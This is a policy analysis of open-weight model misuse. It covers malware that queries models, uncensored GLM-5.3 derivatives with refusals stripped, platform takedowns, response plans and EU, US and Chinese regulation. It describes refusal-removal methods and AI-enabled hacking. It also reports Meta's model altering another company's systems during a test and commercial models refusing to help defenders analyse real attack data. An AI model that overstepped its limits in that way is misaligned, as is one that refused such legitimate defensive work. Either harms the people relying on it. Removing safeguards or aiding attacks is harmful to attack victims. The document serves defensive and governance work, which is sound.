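The most direct evidence of misuse comes from malicious programs that call a model while they run. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that someone had emailed a spying program called LAMEHUG to government offices. The program sent requests through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

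This incident report could establish that somebody had used a particular open-weight model in a real operation, but not that the model had made much difference, because ordinary spyware with a fixed list of commands can do a similar job. Investigators were lucky that the attackers had used a public API. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, no other company would have had records of the requests.

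A month later the security firm ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files. It used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written it as an experiment. ESET had correctly identified the program and its model, but nobody had attacked anyone with it. A monitor should therefore record the discovery of a malicious program separately from evidence that it has harmed someone.

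Programs like these are probably a small share of the malware made with AI models, since someone who uses a model to write malware beforehand leaves no model name in the finished code. Security researchers said in June 2026 that much of the AI-generated malware they had seen was poor, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They may have seen mostly the worst examples, because clumsy code full of a chatbot's explanations is much easier to recognise as AI-generated than good code.

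#### Abuse of closed models

Providers of closed models can see misuse in their own logs, and their reports show what people attempt with models of a given ability. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to extort money from at least 17 organisations. In November it attributed a spying campaign against about 30 targets to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues from these cases that private copies of capable open models could let criminals direct teams of hacking agents.

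The argument is a reasonable forecast, because these kinds of people have the same motives whichever model they use. When an open-weight model becomes as capable as a closed model that criminals have already abused, a monitor can look for the same pattern of attack. But the reports are about Claude and don't show that anyone has moved to GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. Some criminals may prefer to use a better closed model until the provider bans them.

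#### Records kept by hosts

Most people who want to use a model the size of GLM-5.3 will rent access from a hosting company, whose logs could show both the request and the customer. Hosts differ in what they keep, and some promise "zero data retention", meaning they delete requests and answers immediately. Businesses with confidential data often insist on this.

Promises of zero retention are not always reliable. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that a number of providers had broken theirs, and that OpenRouter had removed 125 supposedly zero-retention services from its listings. An investigator might therefore find records where none should exist. Such records are a poor basis for monitoring, though, because customers did not agree to the retention and the host will presumably fix the problem once somebody exposes it. A monitor should find out before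 an incident what each large host keeps, for how long, and who has authority to search it.

#### Criminal forums

Sellers on criminal forums advertise chatbots that help with fraud or hacking, and investigators can buy access and examine them. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks reported on two products sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had renamed existing models and added instructions to them.

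Such an investigation can identify the model behind a product and show that somebody expects to make money from it. It doesn't reveal how many customers paid or whether any of them succeeded. Counting posts that mention GLM-5.3 would be even weaker evidence, because criminals may be discussing a model they have read about but never run.

#### What to ask investigators to record

Attribution to a model will stay rare if the people who respond to incidents do not look for it. A monitor can ask them to record:

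- the model name in any malicious program, and the address to which the program sent its requests;
- the hashes of any weights on an attacker's computer, which can identify the exact version;
- the name of the host, if the attacker rented access, and the date on which its logs expire;
- whether they looked for evidence of a model at all.

The last item is easy to leave out, but without it a blank field could mean either that the attacker used no AI or that nobody checked.

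### How much the lack of known attacks proves

On 6 October 2026, 39 days after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about such models looked wrong. According to Donweb's summary, the claim was that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert wrote that "there's little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert thought that an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have led to more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger, and expected predictions of unprecedented harm from the current open-weight models to prove false.

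Suppose investigators can trace one incident in 20 to the model behind it. If people used GLM-5.3 in *n* serious incidents, the chance that none is traced is 0.95^*n*. That chance stays above 5 per cent for up to 58 incidents, so finding no traced incidents is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with as many as 58 having occurred.

| Share of incidents traced to a model | Incidents compatible with seeing none |
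|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | up to 13 |
| 1 in 20 | up to 58 |
| 1 in 100 | up to 298 |

The table gives three values because nobody knows the true share of incidents that investigators trace. It is probably higher for spectacular attacks, because victims and governments spend more on investigating them, and lower for attackers who run the model on their own hardware. The share also depends on how much time has passed, since an investigation can take months and Lambert was writing less than six weeks after the release. If investigators eventually trace one incident in 20 but had finished only a quarter of their work by then, the share traced so far would be one in 80, and the limit would rise to 238.

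The same calculation puts a limit on how much harm the model can have caused. If it had been used in 1,000 serious incidents and investigators traced one in 20, they would be expected to name it in about 50, and the chance of naming it in none would be practically zero. People would also notice hospitals or power stations failing across a country, even if nobody could identify the model responsible. The lack of any such reports up to 6 October is good evidence against a catastrophe and fairly good evidence against thousands of serious attacks, but little evidence against dozens.

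Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* at the end of October, after two weeks in which developers and researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the earlier post but admits to being nervous about it and says that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced change. Lambert also points to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have had to lure victims to a prepared website to harm them with it.

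The events of that autumn are weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in either direction. The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, were among the most serious of Black October, and The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in defensive audits with closed models from OpenAI and Google. By 30 November, Nanos and colleagues had listed a $6.34 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies, but they named no model behind any of them. They also listed failures that nobody had shown to be attacks, such as an aviation outage that followed a router upgrade. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

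A rise in attacks after August would not prove that GLM-5.3 was the cause. Closed models improved over the same months, more people were looking for flaws, and news coverage made victims more likely to report attacks. To isolate the effect of GLM-5.3, a monitor would need to compare attacks that the model makes much easier with other attacks, before and after the release. Even then, its effect would be hard to separate from that of Kimi K3 and other open models.

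The number of incidents in which investigators identified any model would be more useful. If they had identified a model in 40 incidents and it was never GLM-5.3, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that GLM-5.3 accounted for no more than about 7 per cent of traceable cases. If they had identified a model in only two, they could conclude almost nothing from the absence of GLM-5.3. Anyone who reports "no known attacks" should also publish this number, the number of incidents they examined and the date they stopped looking.

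## Respond when a dangerous derivative or use is found

Suppose a monitor finds a derivative that no longer refuses harmful requests, has kept the original's hacking ability and has started to attract users. Nobody can delete every copy, but six responses are still possible. The table lists them roughly in order of how soon they take effect.

| Response | Who can act | How fast | What it reaches | What it misses |
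|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or gate the derivative | The hosting platform, after a report from anyone | Hours to weeks | New downloads from that page | Existing copies, re-uploads and other platforms |
| Stop serving it | The company that runs it for customers | Hours, once the company agrees | All that company's customers | Other hosts and private copies |
| Enforce the licence | The developer | Days for a notice, months or years for a lawsuit | Uploaders and companies the developer can identify | Anonymous users, and anything the licence permits |
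| Warn those at risk | The developer, researchers and government security teams | Hours for the warning, weeks or months for the fixes | Possible victims, whichever copy an attacker uses | People who don't hear the warning or can't act on it |
| Publish a corrected version | The developer | Weeks | Users who choose to install it | Users who prefer the old one |
| Change the next release | The developer | Months | Future users | Everyone who has the current weights |

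A developer can pursue several responses at once, such as sending a private warning on the same day as a removal request.

### Hugging Face's rules on hacking models

Anyone can report a model to Hugging Face, which decides how to respond. Its content policy, dated 10 April 2025, lets it remove a model, disable access to it or suspend the uploader's account, according to the archived record in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company may also take the milder step of unranking a model, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*. This presumably makes the model harder to find but leaves it available.

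The policy's two hacking bans cover content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". As reproduced by ConductAtlas, the policy makes clear violations "subject to immediate action".

Neither ban mentions models that lack refusals. Such a model answers whatever people ask, and some people will ask for malware. But it breaks the first ban only if somebody designed it for attacks, and a tester can't determine the designer's purpose from the weights. Two uploaders could publish identical files, one described as a research tool and the other as a weapon, and only the second would clearly violate the policy.

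The ban on generating malicious code is harder to apply, because a broad reading would cover almost any good programming model and a narrow one adds little to the first ban. Even the official GLM-5.3 would fall under the broad reading, since it has built working attacks in tests. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* acknowledges that models' risks need deeper analysis than those of static content. The company also reserves the right to moderate models case by case outside its listed categories, but ConductAtlas points out that the clause defines no criteria, process or notice period.

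GitHub is more explicit about how it judges purpose. Its policy on synthetic media tools lists evidence GitHub may consider, including how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers give. The same kinds of evidence would help someone reporting a hacking model to Hugging Face. Saved copies of the model's description, its advertised uses and any training examples about attacks would be better evidence of its purpose than a low refusal rate, which shows only that the model is uncensored.

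### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. On 11 November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another version of GLM-5.3 without its usual refusals on the platform, and an unrestricted version of a different large model. The uploader had updated one of them within the previous few days, so Hugging Face had evidently not suspended the account.

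The advertised purpose could explain why Hugging Face removed one model and not the surviving GLM-5.3 version, but not why a second uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative was also still available. The removed model's name mentioned offensive use, while the surviving version had a more neutral name. But the second uploader's page described its derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity, and the makers said they had tested it by generating working keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and ransomware.

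Hugging Face may have received a complaint about only one of the two models. It did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had treated them differently. The removal shows that the platform will sometimes act on such a model, but a developer can't use this case to predict whether the next request will succeed.

Users had to accept conditions before downloading the first uploader's surviving version. This kind of gate adds a step and can leave a record of which accounts asked for the files. But on Hugging Face, the uploader sets up the gate and sees the requests. When the uploader is the person who removed the model's refusals, the original developer learns nothing from the gate, and it does not stop anyone who accepts the conditions from misusing the model.

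When people use GitHub to distribute malware or exploits in an active campaign, GitHub usually puts the material behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. It tries to contact the project's owners, keeps restrictions temporary where it can and offers an appeal. A platform that hosts AI models could treat uncensored models with strong hacking ability similarly, controlling access itself rather than leaving that to the uploader.

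Outsiders can't calculate how quickly Hugging Face acted in October, because there is no public log of the upload or of any complaint. The model was available for at most about six weeks, since Z.ai published the original weights on 28 August. Even a much faster response can come too late. *Fake OpenAI Model Spreads Infostealer on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool and distributed password-stealing software. It recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, an average of about 13,600 an hour. A derivative of GLM-5.3 would spread more slowly, because its files are very large and few people can run them.

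Hugging Face has since blocked that repository. A partner, Protect AI, also scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Such scans look for files that attack the person who downloads them. An uncensored model can pass because its files are harmless to the user, and the danger is in what the user asks it to write.

### Where removed models go

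When one platform removes models, users can move them to another. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced that it would ban models depicting real people, and gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models. Users organised an archive on Discord, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* reported that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

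Those models were small and easy to copy, so the same thing would take more effort with a derivative of GLM-5.3. But the order of steps matters for any removal. A developer should first look for copies, then contact every platform that hosts one, all on the same day and without announcing the request beforehand. It should search again a day later and a week later, using both the old name and the methods for tracing renamed models.

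Clear rules don't guarantee removal either. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of them on the platform. Their explicit file names made their purpose clear, so uncertainty about it can't explain why they were still available.

### What Nvidia's purchase changes

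The chipmaker Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In the announcement, it promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. It also said its engineering could improve "safety" and model evaluation, but gave no details and did not mention content moderation.

No change to the rules on hacking models has been documented so far. The content policy that ConductAtlas captured on 21 October was the same version it had captured on 22 August, before the announcement. The removal in early October came after the announcement, but no published source connects the two.

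Questions about Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face have mostly concerned competition. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) asks whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. Nvidia has a commercial interest in people running open models, since many of them will buy or rent its chips. It can also afford more moderators than Hugging Face could. A developer with a response plan should check whether its contacts at Hugging Face still have the same jobs and authority.

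### The dispute over uncensored models

Critics of these models accept that skilled criminals can remove refusals themselves, but worry about the models reaching everyone else. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a criminal doing this privately is different from a platform distributing the result to anyone who wants it. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks their possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

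Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the refusal-removal tool Heretic, replies that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research. This is the developer's own view, and he gives no figures to support it, but Woodward also accepts that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws.

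The best documented example of defenders using an open-weight model comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an autonomous system of AI agents carried out tens of thousands of actions against the company. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models behind commercial APIs, but this did not work. The analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack data, which can look like a request for help with hacking. Staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble.

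This case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders and that a model they can run themselves is useful. It is weaker evidence that uncensored derivatives are useful, because the accounts mention GLM-5.2 itself, not a version with refusals removed. Irregular also found that the official GLM-5.3 refused none of its hacking tasks. When the original model already complies, removing its refusals helps both defenders and attackers less. The derivative matters more for requests the original would refuse, so a platform deciding whether to keep hosting it should ask for examples of legitimate work that involves such requests.

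Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals can be removed, feels "a bit torn" and wants researchers to look for a middle way. According to 何, this would let people customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. A version that helps analyse malware but still refuses to write ransomware would serve the Hugging Face investigators. Nobody could stop users from removing the remaining refusals, but a platform could host this version without distributing a ready-made attack tool.

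### Companies that sell uncensored access

Few criminals own hardware that can run GLM-5.3, so a hosted version may be more useful to them than a download. By 8 September, 11 days after Z.ai released the weights, a startup was selling API access to a version whose refusals it had weakened. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company offers this version for offensive cyber operations, red teaming (authorised attacks that test a client's defences) and testing AI agents. The company does not publish the modified weights.

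A request to Hugging Face would not affect this service. The startup made the derivative, runs it and earns money from it, so asking it to stop means asking it to give up a product. But it controls the only official copy and can check who its customers are, keep logs, refuse particular requests and close accounts, none of which an uploader of weights can do. A developer could reasonably begin by asking which of these it does, since a service that sells only to verified security firms and investigates abuse is very different from one that accepts anonymous payment.

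If the host refuses to cooperate, the developer can turn to the companies the host depends on. These may include a cloud provider that rents it computing power, a service such as OpenRouter that sends it customers, and the firms that handle its payments. Civitai's ban shows that payment processors can get a platform to change its rules when complaints have not. Payment processors can also push out lawful work, and they are less able than the host to judge a security tool, so the developer should give them specific evidence of abuse.

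The developer should ask a host to preserve its records before asking it to stop serving the model. If the host deletes the service and its logs together, investigators lose the best evidence of who used the model.

### Enforcing the licence

Only the rights holder, normally the developer, can enforce a licence. Z.ai has little to enforce against most makers of uncensored derivatives, because its licence for GLM-5.3 permits altered versions and the startup is presumably too small to need Z.ai's security review. An uploader who drops the licence text may be in breach, but could fix this by restoring the text, without taking the model down.

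A developer who wants a stronger claim has to write it into the licence before release, for example by forbidding the distribution of versions with the safeguards removed. Such a term would also affect researchers who share altered models to study them, so it would need an exception. The term might also fail in court, because it would again raise the question of whether copyright protects weights at all, which Meta left open in 2023.

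A copyright notice to Hugging Face can also lapse. If the uploader files a valid counter-notice, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. A report under the content policy is usually the better first step, because anyone can make one and the outcome doesn't depend on who owns the weights.

### Warning the people at risk

A warning is the only response that helps against copies nobody can find. If a derivative can exploit a flaw in a program, a warning lets the program's developers fix the flaw, which protects users from every copy of the model and from other models too.

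Who to warn depends on what the monitor has found. The monitor should privately tell a software's maintainers about a flaw that has no fix, and should send evidence of a planned attack to the target and the national computer emergency team. A general rise in ability, such as the one between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, justifies a public notice telling defenders which kinds of attack have become easier and what to fix first.

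Maintainers of free software often lack the time to act on such a notice. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai offered a programme in which maintainers can have a GLM model scan their code for bugs, Axios reported. Boudier advises companies to set up a model on their own machines before an attack, so that they don't discover during an incident that a commercial model won't help.

A public warning can also advertise the derivative, so it should describe what the model can do and how to defend against it, but omit the model's name and address. The developer can send those details and the file hashes privately to platforms, hosts and investigators, who need them.

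### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

AISI recommends safer replacements but gives no figures for how many users switch to them, and there seem to be no published measurements of this for any open-weight model. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that people keep using old versions.

The LAMEHUG spying program, which CERT-UA reported in July 2025, used a Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had published in November 2024, even though Alibaba had released the next generation, Qwen3, for free in April. One of the criminal chatbots that Cato Networks described in June 2025 ran on Mixtral, a model family that dates from December 2023. Users have no reason to replace an old model that does the job. These models' successors were generally more capable, but a version corrected to refuse more requests is worse for anyone who wants those requests answered, so such users are even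 less likely to adopt it.

Commercial hosts have a different reason to keep an old version. Their customers build products around its behaviour, and any change may break those products. Two hosts kept serving WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it.

Derivatives don't receive the correction either. Suppose a developer repairs a model a month after release, when people have already made 500 derivatives from it. Each derivative is a modified copy of the old weights, so its maker would have to repeat the modifications on the repaired version. Many will have lost interest by then. The developer can at least write to the makers of the most popular derivatives.

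New downloads are easier to influence. The sample code on Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* loads the model by name, without specifying a version. If Z.ai put corrected files in the same place, people running that code for the first time would get them by default. The developer should still give the new files a visible version number and publish hashes for both the old and new files, so that testers know which version they have.

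A corrected version can fail even when most users install it. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a model honestly and 50 people use it for crime. If 9,000 of the organisations install the corrected version and none of the criminals do, uptake is almost 90 per cent, but the criminals can do everything they could before. The same uptake would be an excellent result for a fault that harms honest users, such as a hidden backdoor or a tendency to encourage self-harm, which is the kind of fault corrected versions are meant to fix.

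### Changing the next release

The developer regains full control only with its next model, so what it learns from a dangerous derivative should affect how it releases that model, and whether it publishes the weights at all. If hosts were the main route to misuse, the developer can include conditions for hosts of every size in the next licence. If the first uncensored version appeared within a day, as happened with GLM-5.3, the developer should assume the same will happen again and finish warning defenders before it uploads the weights.

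A developer can face the decision to release its next model's weights fairly soon. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 73 days after those of GLM-5.2. A developer on that schedule has to review its incidents while the next model is still in training, or the findings will come too late to inform the release decision.

### A response plan to write before release

The plan needs triggers that two people would apply the same way. The thresholds and deadlines below are suggestions for a model with serious hacking ability, and a developer should adjust them to its own tests and staff.

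| Trigger | First action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A derivative's page advertises it for attacks on other people's systems | Save the page and file hashes, search for copies and report all of them to the platforms | 4 hours |
| A derivative complies with at least 80 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests and keeps at least 90 per cent of the original's hacking score | Ask platforms to gate or remove it, with the test results attached | 24 hours after the test |
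| A company sells access to such a derivative | Ask about its customer checks and logs; if it doesn't reply, contact its suppliers | 24 hours, then 3 days |
| Investigators link the model to an attack | Ask the host to preserve its records and alert the national computer emergency team | 1 hour |
| A test finds a serious flaw in someone's software | Tell the maintainers privately | The same day |
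| The official version has a fault that harms ordinary users | Publish a notice, then decide whether to release a correction | 24 hours, then 7 days |
| Two or more of these events in a month | Review whether to delay or withhold the next model's weights | 14 days |

If a fingerprint is the only evidence of a derivative's origin, the developer should confirm the match with a second method before naming the parent model in a complaint. The results of the refusal and hacking tests are valid regardless of the model's origin.

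**Contacts.** For each action, the plan should name a person inside the company and a deputy, including someone who can approve a public warning at night. It should also list contacts at every platform and large host that carries the model, contacts at the main security agencies, and an outside lawyer who has already read the licence. Hugging Face has separate addresses for copyright notices and complaints about its moderation decisions, as well as an ordinary reporting link, so the plan should state when to use each. The company should send every contact a test message a week before release. If a legal deadline is shorter than the one in the table, the legal deadline takes priority.

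The developer should keep a public log of these cases. Each entry should record when the developer found the problem, what evidence it had, whom it contacted, when they replied and what they did. The log should include refusals and unanswered requests, as well as the uploader's side if the uploader disputes the complaint. While a dangerous model is still online, its entry can identify it by number instead of name. An independent organisation should hold the full record so that the developer can't drop the cases that went badly.

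The log should also follow each case after a platform removes the model. Suppose a developer sends 40 removal requests, platforms grant 30 of them, and 12 of the removed models reappear within a month. The developer could report that platforms granted 75 per cent of its requests, but only 18 of the 40 models, or 45 per cent, stayed down for the month.

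## What laws and official guidance require after release

European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to track them after release and report serious incidents. In China, official guidance recommends this, and regulators can use that guidance to judge developers. In the United States, it is voluntary.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* classifies them mainly by the computing used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations. The rules normally apply to a model that generates text, speech, images or video if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning that it is about as capable as the most advanced models and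 could do serious harm across the EU. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable.

Developers who publish weights under a free licence are exempt from some duties, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities. The licence must let people use, change and share the model without monetisation, so a licence with special conditions for large hosts, like GLM-5.3's, might not qualify. The exemption never applies to models with systemic risk.

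The rules also cover developers outside Europe, because offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market there. Z.ai therefore has the full set of duties if GLM-5.3's training exceeded 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. Either can happen during training, before the weights are released. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model reached the threshold.

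These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission published these dates before an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act in 2026. The Omnibus is best known for postponing the separate rules on high-risk AI systems, but the 2027 date is still worth checking against the amended text.

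### What an EU provider must watch and report

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, and protect it against theft, though theft hardly matters once anyone can download the weights. The provider must also "track, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

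A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, or by justifying another approach. The Code's safety and security chapter suggests some ways to monitor a model without usage logs, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the Code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor. The Code therefore encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

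The same chapter sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. A provider has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to people's health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

That starting point makes sense for a company with logs, but a provider of open weights may never learn that an attacker used its model, in which case the deadline never begins. The duty to track incidents should prevent a provider from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents, but the AI Office will have to decide how much searching is enough. A provider can strengthen its case by keeping dated records of its searches and its requests to investigators, including those that found nothing.

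### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Most people who fine-tune a model take on none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data.

Many developers do not publish how much computing they used. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's commentary, a modifier who cannot find or estimate that figure should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

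Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than a third of 10^25 FLOP. A fast graphics processor, which can do about 10^15 operations a second, would need more than 900,000 hours to do that much, which would cost nearly $2 million at $2 an hour. The removal reported in *Badllama 3* took 45 minutes. The people who upload uncensored derivatives, and the startup that sells access to one, are therefore almost certainly not providers of a general-purpose model in the EU, although other laws may apply to what they do.

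The threshold can also miss large gains in ability. By training GLM-5.2 further, Z.ai more than doubled the model's score on one test of building attacks. Another company could attempt the same with the public weights, and it would take on no duties as a provider if it used less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

The Commission set the threshold high to protect the many developers who adapt models for ordinary purposes. A rule that covered every fine-tuned model would burden hobbyists and small firms, and the AI Office could not read all their reports. But the threshold is based on computing, and a change that takes very little computing can make a model much more dangerous. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the underlying test as whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.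 Deliberately removing a very capable model's safeguards could arguably meet that test, however little computing it takes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### What an EU recall could achieve

The Commission may "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The official text shows no change to this article from the Omnibus. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk in other ways, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

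Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request.

A provider that received such a request for an open-weight model could close its download page, stop its API and ask platforms to remove copies. It could not retrieve the copies people already had, as Meta found with LLaMA. The Act's definition of recalling an AI system seems to allow for this, because it covers any measure that aims to get the system back or disable its use, even if the measure fails. Article 93 is addressed to providers, so the Commission cannot use it against an uploader who removed a model's refusals or a platform that stores the modified model.

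A recall would still have some effect, because large companies would probably stop offering a model that its developer had withdrawn at the Commission's request. The threat of a request may be more useful than the request itself. A provider that has announced an open release but not yet uploaded the weights can still agree to delay the release, and the Commission can make that promise binding.

The Commission can demand documents from the provider to decide whether to act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*. It can also test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the Service Desk's *Article 92*. Testing is easy with open weights, since testers can download the model without the provider's help. They could test popular derivatives in the same way, but if the danger came from a small change by an anonymous uploader, the Commission would have no provider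 to send a request to.

### The United States, where testing is voluntary

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models before deciding whether to restrict them. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence about risks, judge it against thresholds, and act if the risks became serious enough.

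President Biden had commissioned the report in an executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and Özcan and colleagues wrote that July that no enforceable US framework specifically governed open-weight models. The government has since done some of the monitoring NTIA proposed. CAISI has published assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and it needs no permission to test weights that anyone can download. NTIA also proposed thresholds that would require someone to act, but CAISI has not paired its assessments with any.

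A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). MacCarthy wrote in an August opinion piece, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), that open-weight models are "apparently" outside the framework. Outsiders cannot confirm its scope because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information. Models outside the framework can still be tested early, as the joint tests of Kimi K3 showed.

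Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic could comply because it had not published the weights.

### Whether a ban could reach platforms and cloud providers

MacCarthy opposes a blanket ban on open models but wants the government to review them and ban those that fail. Some American officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models because their developers had allegedly trained them on the answers of American models. Nvidia and other companies campaigned against this, and MacCarthy thinks they succeeded too well, because open models apparently escaped safety review altogether. He cites Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks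 it should still get the same scrutiny.

Opponents say a review is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers. That comparison is weak because a closed provider can still act against customers who do this. Worst-case testing is a better answer because its results don't depend on the safeguards staying in place.

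Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that people usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law reaches all of these companies. A ban would push the model into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary firms would not look for it.

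Such a ban would work best against the largest models, which are also the most likely to have serious hacking ability. Most people who want to use a model as large as GLM-5.3 depend on a cloud company or host, but many uncensored models are small enough to run at home.

Cloud companies would also need a way to recognise a banned model. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, one host offered it under another name, and customers who rent a bare machine don't have to say what they run on it. A ban that covered only known file hashes would miss every derivative, while requiring cloud companies to inspect their customers' machines would remove much of the privacy that people choose open weights for.

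MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach hosts, developers and customers abroad. China has its own model platforms and cloud companies, and a criminal can rent a server in a third country. He proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and notes that the two countries' police already work together against online scam centres. He would also require any model sold in the United States to meet American safety rules. That would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to comply, but it would not affect those who give their weights away and earn nothing in the United States.

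### What Chinese guidance expects

China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found concern about open models in a Chinese standards roadmap a year earlier.

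TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The framework also criticises closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules, which outsiders cannot easily check and users cannot adjust.

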